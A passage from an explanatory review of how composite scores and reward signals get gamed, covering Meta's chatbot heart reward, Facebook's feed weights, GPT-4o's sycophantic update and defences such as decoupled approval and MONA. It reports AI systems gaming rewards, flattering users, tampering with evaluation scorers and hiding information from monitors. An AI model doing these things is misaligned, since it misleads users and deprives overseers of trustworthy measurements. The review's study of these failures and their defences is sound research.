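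The researchers wrote most of these memories by hand, so the figure does not measure how often an agent would collect such experiences by itself. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds of conversation. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Customers already liked refunds, so the change was in the agent's behavior. Telling agents to treat memories only as reference reduced the average rate of such choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

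### Real users and a weighted reward

Companies can also train on the reactions of real users, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test at Meta that varied the weight given to such reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can give a message a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used it as one of three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so the weights divided the training among the objectives instead of combining three scores for the same answer.

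Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table gives the changes in hearts and in the helpfulness model's score compared with the version trained without hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
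| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. It once did so several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish.

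This test is the most direct evidence here that giving more weight to an easily gamed indicator produces more gaming with real users. The people who ran the test chose the weights by hand, so it does not show which weights an optimisation procedure would have chosen. The policy exploited a habit users already had. Comparing how often different groups give hearts cannot show whether the chatbot also changed what its users like.

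Some users may have given more hearts because they preferred the warmer tone, so the increase need not reflect gaming. The largest increases came in role play, relationship support and companionship, where tone is part of what people want. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts in training only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. A friendly farewell could then still earn credit at the end of a conversation, but not when it replaces an answer.

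## Observations of deployed systems

Companies rarely alter their products as neatly as Meta did in its test with hearts, and they publish little about the weights they use. Most of what outsiders know about these weights comes from leaked documents and from explanations companies gave after something went wrong.

### Facebook's points for engagement

Facebook orders the posts in each user's News Feed by a single weighted score, which combines predicted responses, such as likes and comments, with other factors. Some weights are negative. Meta doesn't publish the weights, but in 2021 two newspapers reported some of them from internal documents.

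The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each of five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as much as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so suggests a stronger impression. It also tended to put high weights on new features that it wanted people to use. The multiplier for live video could reach 600, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast.

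In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave product managers the goal of helping people interact more with friends and family. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, list the points that it used to measure success:

| Response to a post | Points |
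|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers raised or lowered these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The ranking weights may not always have matched the points, since Merrill and Oremus report that in 2018 Facebook cut the weight of a reaction to four times that of a like.

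Zuckerberg justified the change with research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting, and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The company also had a business motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

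### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted all these shares and comments as significant, the post would have earned 870,000 points before multipliers, the same as 870,000 likes would earn. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in the ranking because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

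Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard comparable complaints in Taiwan and India. The agreement between countries makes these accounts more credible, although parties may want to blame Facebook for their own tone. The research firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose 43% in the 15 months after autumn 2017, but this is weaker evidence because the period began with clashes over Catalan independence.

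The parties shifted their effort toward what Facebook scored. Their posts attracted real comments, which Facebook counted correctly, even if many were not the meaningful conversations that the score was supposed to promote. People also interfered with the measurement more directly. A comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, so they used such comments to push posts up the feed.

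### What Facebook found and changed

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news, and found a high proportion of such content among reshared posts too. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singles out anger, although all five reactions had the same weight. The number of clicks on each reaction supports this objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction and one per like, anger would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from love and 63 billion from likes. Anger therefore had little influence on the feed as a whole, but it could matter a lot for the posts that provoked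 it.

Facebook could also reduce the score of a post that its systems classified as harmful, often by half. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion, and halving those scores still left the posts at the top of the feed. This is an extreme case of compensation, because enough predicted engagement could outweigh any single penalty for harm.

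The company adjusted the weights repeatedly over the next few years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Reactions go from 5 likes to 4 |
| April 2019 | Facebook begins to demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions |
| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, predicted responses further down a chain of reshares count for less |
| 2020 | All reactions go down to 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | Anger goes to 0, love and sad go up to 2 |
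| January 2021 | Facebook caps the weight on live video at 60 |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts |

As part of the adjustments around September 2020, single-character comments also stopped counting.

Staff had proposed lower weights for several reactions in July 2019, more than a year before the weight for anger fell to zero. Managers rejected the plan at the last minute because they did not want to treat one emotion differently from another. In April 2020, a team asked Zuckerberg to extend the change for reshare chains beyond civic and health posts. According to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it caused a material loss of meaningful social interactions. The company was judging a correction to the score by its effect on that same score. The correction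 was likely to look harmful because it removed points that the team considered undeserved.

After Facebook cut the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active as before. The reduction is the best evidence in the Facebook documents that the weights affected quality, but Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, and Merrill and Oremus do not describe a control group. The finding also concerns what users saw, which can improve even if publishers keep producing the same posts.

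Facebook disputed some of the wider conclusions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not their source. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, accepted that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways and said a dedicated team worked to limit this.

### Weights calculated from Facebook data

Facebook's employees chose its weights by judgement and testing. Milli and colleagues examined what weights calculated from data might have done instead. They used a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, which included counts of each reaction users gave. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. The analysis covered links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a given month, which accounted for about 90% of views.

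The researchers first needed a measure of how much users valued a link. They counted each love reaction as 1 and each other reaction according to its correlation with love. If likes had a correlation of 0.7 with love and angry reactions 0.1, for example, a link with 100 loves, 200 likes and 50 angry reactions would have a value of 100 + 140 + 5 = 245. They then compared three sets of weights:

- Facebook's 2017 weights gave each emoji reaction five times the weight of a like.
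- The value-only weights were proportional to each reaction's correlation with love.
- The noise-adjusted weights divided this correlation by the variance of the predictions for that reaction.

Milli and colleagues calculated the second and third sets from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. The noise-adjusted weights produced the most user value, beating even the value-only weights, which would have been the best possible if the predictions had contained no noise. The links that the noise-adjusted weights ranked highest also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's fact-checking partners, and came from websites with better quality ratings, although neither outcome was used to set the weights.

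This result favours optimised weights, at least where nobody can respond to them. The researchers reordered old links, so no user saw the new rankings and no publisher could adapt to them. They measured value using the same reactions as the scores, and a love reaction may be a poor guide to what users would value on reflection. The comparison also left out comments and shares, which received the most points in 2018, so it does not show what would have happened if Facebook had replaced its later formula.

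Publishers' responses might have changed the result. The theory behind the noise-adjusted weights assumes that competitors are equally able and that manipulation does not change the value of the content, but the Polish and Spanish parties described changing the content itself. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that such responses are hard to measure, partly because experiments on publishers can interfere with experiments on users.

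The noise-adjusted weights put the most weight on love and wow, while the value-only weights favoured love and like, so wow must owe its high weight to predictions with relatively little variance. But Facebook's own research had found that wow, haha and angry reactions were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. The noise-adjusted weights still reduced misinformation in the 2017 data, perhaps because they moved weight away from other reactions. If Facebook had adopted them, publishers would have had a reason to produce more astonishing stories, and data from before the change could not show how many of those stories would be false.

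### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a similar mistake with an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were then talking to in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

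OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as feedback OpenAI already used to teach its models, and it does not mention a new reward. It proposes weighting long-term satisfaction heavily.

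The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about training. OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

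The two explanations are compatible but have different remedies. If the problem was short-term feedback, OpenAI could ask users for their opinion later. If the problem was the balance between signals, even later feedback would need other signals strong enough to offset it.

OpenAI says that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone. An invented example shows how such changes can do harm in combination. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on signals that favour agreeable answers. If the agreeable signals have a combined weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.5·w exceeds 0.3·(1 − w), which means when w is above 0.375. Three changes that each move 0.15 of the weight from the primary signal to the agreeable ones would be harmless alone or in pairs.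 All three together would bring w to 0.45 and make the flattering answer score higher, even though the primary signal would score both answers exactly as before.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the problem. The new model generally did well on offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and other abilities, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

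The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well on the ratings, and probably on the side-by-side preferences, even if its answers had not improved. The expert testers' impressions were closer to an independent reference score, though nobody had quantified them.

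OpenAI knows its own training better than outsiders do, but it calls its findings an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports no experiment in which it removed only the feedback signal. It does not publish how much weight it gives each signal or how it combines them. Meta's test with hearts is stronger evidence that giving weight to user feedback causes such changes.

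Commentators outside OpenAI focused on the new signal, an additional reward based on thumbs ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who understood this to be the company's first such reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI's first explanation makes it less clear what was new.

The model could get better ratings without changing its users, because people can prefer agreement from the start. Neither explanation contains evidence that the update made users more susceptible to agreement. In the terms used for the training experiments, the model exploited a weakness that the raters already had.

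### Agents that targeted their evaluations

More recently, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation tried to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and that their efforts to satisfy the scorer did not improve their results.

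In these incidents, the agents tried to influence measurement but did not game a composite score. They were trying to get a passing verdict on individual tasks, so there were no weights to exploit and no strong indicator to offset a weak one. The incidents also occurred in internal tests, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards and monitoring of its public products. They are therefore better evidence of what such agents can attempt than of how often deployed agents attempt it.

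A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports that the model's explicit reasoning about how it will be graded is more common in evaluation and training tasks than in deployment.

The way suspected cheating is scored can greatly change even a single indicator. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours when attempts classified as cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. A composite that included this estimate would therefore depend on how cheating was scored as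 well as on its published weights.

### Weights, self-influence or both

The cases differ in who set the weights, and in whether an AI system affected its own readings.

| Case | Role of weights | Self-influence by an AI system | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed | Central, chosen by staff | Possible, but not shown | Good on the weights and on publishers' responses, weaker on cause |
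| Reordered Facebook links | Central, calculated from data | None, because nobody could respond | Good for old data, none for live use |
| GPT-4o update | Probably important, chosen by OpenAI | Yes, through answers that pleased raters | Moderate, from the company's own early assessment |
| Agents in OpenAI's evaluation | None | Attempted, on the scorer and records | Strong for the attempts, limited for deployed products |

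The GPT-4o update is the closest deployed example of a system gaming a composite score by influencing its own indicators. OpenAI added a new signal to a composite reward, which changed the reward's balance, and the model then produced answers that people rated more highly than they deserved. But OpenAI has not isolated the effect of the new signal, and the model did not change how people judged its answers.

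Facebook's feed could be a second example if the party being scored is the ranking software rather than the publishers. The company measured the software's success by the points that users generated, and the software chose what those users saw. The software could gain points by exploiting users' existing habits or by making them more inclined to argue. The internal research described by Hagey and Horwitz and by Merrill and Oremus does not separate these two effects.

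Neither company set its weights automatically. The only weights here that came from a formula are Milli and colleagues', and they never ranked a live feed. Therefore, no documented case clearly combines optimised weights with an AI system that changed its own indicators.

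## Defences and how far each has been tested

A builder who expects gaming can change the rule that combines the indicators, the indicators themselves, what the scored party knows about them, or how the party's actions affect its own feedback. Most of these defences address either shifts of effort or interference with measurement, and some reduce one while making the other worse.

### Aggregation and thresholds

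The table compares a lopsided system with a balanced one on three equally weighted indicators. The last column shows the lopsided system after its weakest reading rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Rule | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The lopsided system scores slightly higher than the balanced one on the arithmetic mean, but well below it on the geometric mean and the minimum, where high scores on some indicators make up less for low scores on others.

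However, these rules also give a system the most to gain from influencing its weakest indicator. Under the geometric mean, the effect of a small rise in an indicator is inversely proportional to the indicator's level. For the lopsided system, a small rise in the indicator at 0.1 therefore adds nine times as much to the score as the same rise in one at 0.9, and more than four times as much as it would under the arithmetic mean. This directs effort where it is needed if only better work can raise the weak indicator, but it backfires if the system can influence the reading. In the last column, 0.2 points of pure padding are enough to put the lopsided system ahead of the balanced one. The minimum is harder to exploit in this example, since the padding would have to reach 0.6, but until then raising any other indicator does not improve the system's score.

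*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a weighted geometric mean of ten measures of an AI agent's abilities, such as planning, memory and tool use, to penalise lopsided systems. The penalty for one low score shrinks as the number of measures grows. With equal weights, an agent at 0.8 on nine measures and 0.1 on the tenth would score 0.65, compared with 0.73 under the arithmetic mean. But a zero on any measure makes the composite score zero unless the designer sets a floor, and Chojecki's scale gives a zero to any agent at or below the baseline.

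An agent could also influence a weak reading on autonomy, one of the ten measures. Autonomy depends on how many actions the agent takes without interruption, up to a cap, so the agent could raise it by splitting its work into smaller steps or by not asking for help when it should.

Setting a minimum for each dimension also prevents a high score on one from making up for a failing score on another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that regulators approve an AI system for a particular use only if it reaches a minimum on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each confidence interval must also clear the threshold, so a score of 72 with a margin of 5 would fail a threshold of 70. The proposal defines risk and third-party effects as amounts of harm, so their scales have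 to be reversed for the rule to make sense.

Thresholds concentrate the reward at one score. If approval requires a score of 50, a system gains nothing by improving from 10 to 49, gains approval at 50, and gains nothing from improving further. A system just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to influence its measured score. Waiting-time targets had this effect on English hospitals.

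*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends fixed goals in some cases because they remove the reason to push a measure to extremes. A salesperson with a set target has less reason to steal credit from colleagues than one who is paid for every sale. But Manheim warns that people treat limits as targets. After regulators capped the working hours of flight crews, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, which may have left them more overworked than before.

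Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic examples, and Saparning argues mainly by analogy with aircraft and medicines. Two training experiments provide better evidence. In one, conjunctive rubrics recovered part of the quality lost under a weighted sum. In the other, a small model trained toward a target on each of two indicators did better than one trained on a fixed sum. Neither experiment gave the model much control over its own indicator readings, so they support these rules mainly as a defence against a model shifting its effort between indicators.

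### One score for equivalent content

If two answers have the same content but get different marks, a system can gain by choosing the wording that the judge prefers. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in safety audits of recommender systems. The auditor scores each item for harm and accepts the platform if the average score of everything the platform shows stays within a budget. The platform can often choose among several versions of the same harmful item, with different captions, thumbnails or phrasing, and some versions get lower harm scores.

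Their Proposition 4.1 states that if two equivalent versions have different scores, the platform can change the audit result without changing the substance of what it shows. The proof compares a platform that shows only the first version with one that shows only the second. Both show equivalent content, but their audit results differ.

The proposed repair gives every version the highest harm score found among its equivalents. This is the smallest correction that gives equivalent versions the same score without lowering any version's score, because the shared score must be at least as high as the highest original score among them.

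The repaired score also limits the true harm. If every group of harmful items has a repaired score of at least α, the harmful share of what the platform shows is at most the average score divided by α. With an α of 0.85 and a budget that caps the average score at 0.20, no more than 23.5% of what the platform shows can be harmful. Without the repair, the lowest-scoring harmful version in the paper's example has a score of 0.10. The same calculation then gives 200%, which doesn't limit the harmful share.

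Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on 500 randomly generated catalogues. In each one, the platform chose the most profitable content that would pass the audit.

| Scoring | Harmful share | Platform's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Each version scored separately | 1.00 | 0.887 |
| Average of equivalent versions | 0.266 | 0.712 |
| Highest of equivalent versions | 0.116 | 0.684 |

When the auditor scored each version separately, the platform could show only harmful content and still pass. The repair removed most of the harm but also reduced the platform's benefit by more than a fifth. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that each harmful item had a low-scoring twin that was slightly more profitable. Another example took its groups from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, but again used invented scores. In that example, the repair reduced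 the harmful share from 0.47 to 0.17.

The main difficulty is deciding which items are equivalent. If the auditor wrongly labels one harmful version as harmless, the platform can show that version to everyone, so high average agreement among annotators is not enough. Long chains of equivalent items are also risky, because each step may preserve the meaning while the first and last items differ. If a detector misses every version of a harmful item, the highest score among them is still close to zero.

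For a measure of quality, the corresponding cautious rule would give every version of an answer the lowest score that any equivalent version receives. If a judge gave 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three wordings of the same answer, all three would get 0.4. This removes the reward for flattering wording, which a stronger judge only reduces, but it also penalises good answers that have one low-scoring paraphrase. The guarantee covers a finite, published set of versions, and a language model can always write a new one. The rule also doesn't help when a judge reads an explanation into an answer that lacks one, because answers with and without the explanation are not equivalent.

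### Measuring how easily a score moves

Before choosing a remedy, a builder may want to know how open a score is to gaming. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, propose a manipulability index for this. Their setting is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data and may receive rewards based on its measured performance. For each change of behaviour open to one participant, they calculate

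rise in the score / (rise in true benefit + ε)

A fall counts as zero in both places, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The index is the largest value that any participant can reach.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and a participant can pad an indicator by 0.1 without any real benefit. If the indicator has a weight of 0.5, the score rises by 0.05, and the ratio of score gain to true benefit plus ε is 5. An honest improvement that raises the score by 0.05 and the true benefit by 0.04 has a ratio of 1. If the builder refits the weights and the padded indicator's weight rises to 0.8, the ratio for padding rises to 8. Calculating the index before and after a refit would reveal some of the danger that past data cannot show.

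The index is a limited guide. Its value depends on ε, and it doesn't distinguish harmless padding from padding that does serious damage, because the formula treats any fall in benefit as zero. A value of exactly zero rules out gaming, but only because no change in behaviour can raise the score, so the score can't reward honest improvement either. Builders should therefore aim for a low value rather than zero.

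Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the index by trying out known gaming strategies in a test environment, or by looking for past incidents in the logs. Both methods can miss strategies that nobody has tried, so they tend to underestimate the index. Manheim recommends that designers imagine how people would game a measure before introducing it, which takes less effort but has the same weakness.

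The paper also calculates how large penalties must be to stop gaming. If gaming earns 3 more than honest work and raises the expected number of detected violations from 0.1 to 0.6, the penalty per violation must be at least 3/0.5 = 6. If audits flag honest and dishonest work equally often, no penalty is large enough. Strong penalties can discourage useful cooperation that happens to look suspicious. Kim and colleagues claim that such cooperation always survives at the lowest penalty that stops gaming, but their proof does not establish this. If the only useful form of cooperation earns an extra 1 and adds 0.5 detected violations, a penalty of 2 stops it, well below the 6 needed to stop gaming.

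The paper reports that simulations and a small experiment in federated image classification fit the framework's predictions. The index helps a builder choose among weights, audits and penalties, but does not stop gaming by itself.

### Secrecy, randomness and later choices

Manheim argues for keeping measures secret because people cannot target a measure they do not know. Students, for example, know an exam's subject but not its questions, so their best preparation is to study the subject. The goal must still be clear, or people have nothing to work toward. Secrecy also becomes less effective as people see who is rewarded and infer why, so Manheim advises using a secret measure once and then replacing it.

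Choosing the measure afterwards goes further, because there is nothing to leak while people are acting. To avoid arbitrariness, the builder can announce a list of indicators in advance and later decide only which to drop or how to weight them, preferably through an independent third party. Indicators that people have obviously gamed can then get a low weight, which discourages gaming. The drawbacks are delayed feedback, a sense of unfairness and a new opportunity for corruption among those who choose. Reinforcement learning needs a reward in every round, so this method is better suited to choosing among finished models than to training them.

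The builder can also draw the weights at random. Manheim argues that uncertain weights make gaming harder and, on average, less rewarding. Whether they make it less rewarding depends on what they are compared with. In the earlier example with two indicators, suppose the builder tosses a coin to decide which indicator gets a weight of 0.8 and which gets 0.2. If the scored party knows the result before it acts, average inflation is 0.374, the midpoint of 0.644 and 0.104. If it does not, it prepares for the average weights, and inflation is 0.275, the same as under fixed equal weights.

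Random weights protect against a party that would adapt to each draw. They do not reduce the average gain from padding for a party that cares only about its average score, but they can discourage one that dislikes risk. Rubric Dropout, which randomly drops criteria during training, mostly improved reference scores.

Diversification, or adding indicators, mainly addresses neglect of what the score leaves out. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, the school has a reason to cut art and science. Adding even a crude measure of time spent on art gives it a reason not to cut art. But Manheim warns that more indicators do not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more subjects, for example, does not prevent cheating on tests. The builder of the score also has more weaknesses to find when there are more indicators.

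Computer security experts have long objected to relying on secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtained the system. Claude Shannon later put the assumption more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used".

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it gives the system's owners false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding faults. An attacker can still discover a hidden flaw. Security researchers therefore often report a flaw privately and publish it once the developer has had time to fix it.

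Deployed systems suggest that hiding the scoring criteria may not prevent gaming. Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's ranking without seeing its weights, and the hidden scorer in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation gave agents a reason to break into another company. A model in training does not need to look for the criteria, because each reward carries some information about them.

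Publishing the method is compatible with secrecy if the secret part is small and easy to replace. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the key secret. A builder could likewise publish the indicators, the aggregation rule and the possible range of weights, and hide only the current test questions or the latest random draw. Outsiders could then criticise the method, but the scored party wouldn't know exactly what to prepare for. However, publication can also expose weaknesses that the builder cannot repair. Unlike a good cipher, which stays secure when everyone knows how it works, a composite score that omits something important becomes easier to game once the omission is known.

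Manheim's argument rests on reasoning and on examples from schools, business and government, and Hall and colleagues draw on the history of security. Neither paper reports an experiment that tested an AI system on the same score with and without secrecy.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

If an agent can tamper with its feedback, ordinary training rewards tampering. To prevent this, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action it receives feedback on. At each step, the policy chooses two actions independently of each other. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates how desirable the other, called the query, would be. The program then trains the policy only on that rating.

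Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It starts by choosing each half of the time. Under ordinary training, work receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the action the agent takes and the action the supervisor rates are instead chosen separately, tampering happens half of the time whichever action is being rated, so it adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

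The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let g be the change in the policy that makes the query more likely, and c the amount that tampering adds to the rating. The average update is

average of (rating + c)·g = average of rating·g + (average of c)·(average of g)

The last term splits into a product of two averages because the action that produced c was chosen independently of the query. The average of g is zero, since making some choices more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Tampering therefore contributes nothing to the average update.

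Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
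| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards, feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The best version tampered no more often than an agent whose training feedback was out of its reach. Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when they happened to pass the blocks, but did not seek them out. The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. This is a reason to avoid training agents with a penalty for detected gaming.

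The supervisor in this test was a program trained on the true rewards, so it identified good actions much more reliably than a human would. A person would have to judge an action's long-term effects in advance. The results are averages of two training runs.

The proof also requires tampering to add the same amount to every rating. If tampering added 10 only when the queried action was also tampering, the average rating would be 5 for tampering and still 1 for work, so the agent would learn to tamper. This limits the method's use for composite scores, because an agent that edited the weights would usually raise the scores of some answers more than others. A judge's bias toward flattery also depends on the answer itself, so rating a different answer does not remove it.

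### Approval in advance instead of later results

Decoupling deals with actions that corrupt the next piece of feedback. An agent may also set up an advantage several steps ahead, for instance by writing an easy test that it will later have to pass. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) removes the reward for such preparation. It scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and later outcomes do not affect that score.

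In the causal diagram for this method, no path leads from later rewards to the payoff for an earlier action. The paper's Theorem 3.1 therefore implies that the agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on a programming task in which the agent helped to create its own indicator. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With *MONA*, it earned less reward and wrote better code. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told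 the model to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the effect sizes may not carry over to normal use.

In a second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With *MONA*, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

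A simple grid world showed the same pattern over more steps. An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could get more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. It learned to do this only when training took enough future steps into account.

The defence fails if approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the researchers used the outcome as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the copy responded to that tone.

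This conflicts with the earlier remedy for shopping assistants, in which simulated customers gave better feedback after learning how their purchases turned out. Feedback based on results can expose a misleading answer, but it also rewards an agent for manipulating those results. *MONA* favours approval in advance and leaves misleading single answers to other methods, such as better oversight.

Gaming that takes only one step therefore remains possible. The programming agent could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem, and it still has an incentive to persuade the overseer. The theorem covers only incentives within an episode, so a developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best final score could bring back selection for influence, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

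This method prevents the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer does not foresee. AlphaGo, a program that beat a leading human player at Go, once made a move that experts at first thought was a mistake, and training that depended on their approval would probably have discouraged it. When the researchers made the approval less accurate in the grid world, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. They did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, and thought developers could still address gaming in those systems through monitoring.

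### Comparison of the defences

| Defence | Route blocked | Kind of evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean or minimum | Neglect of weak indicators | Calculation, and training with related rules | Pays most for influence on the weakest reading |
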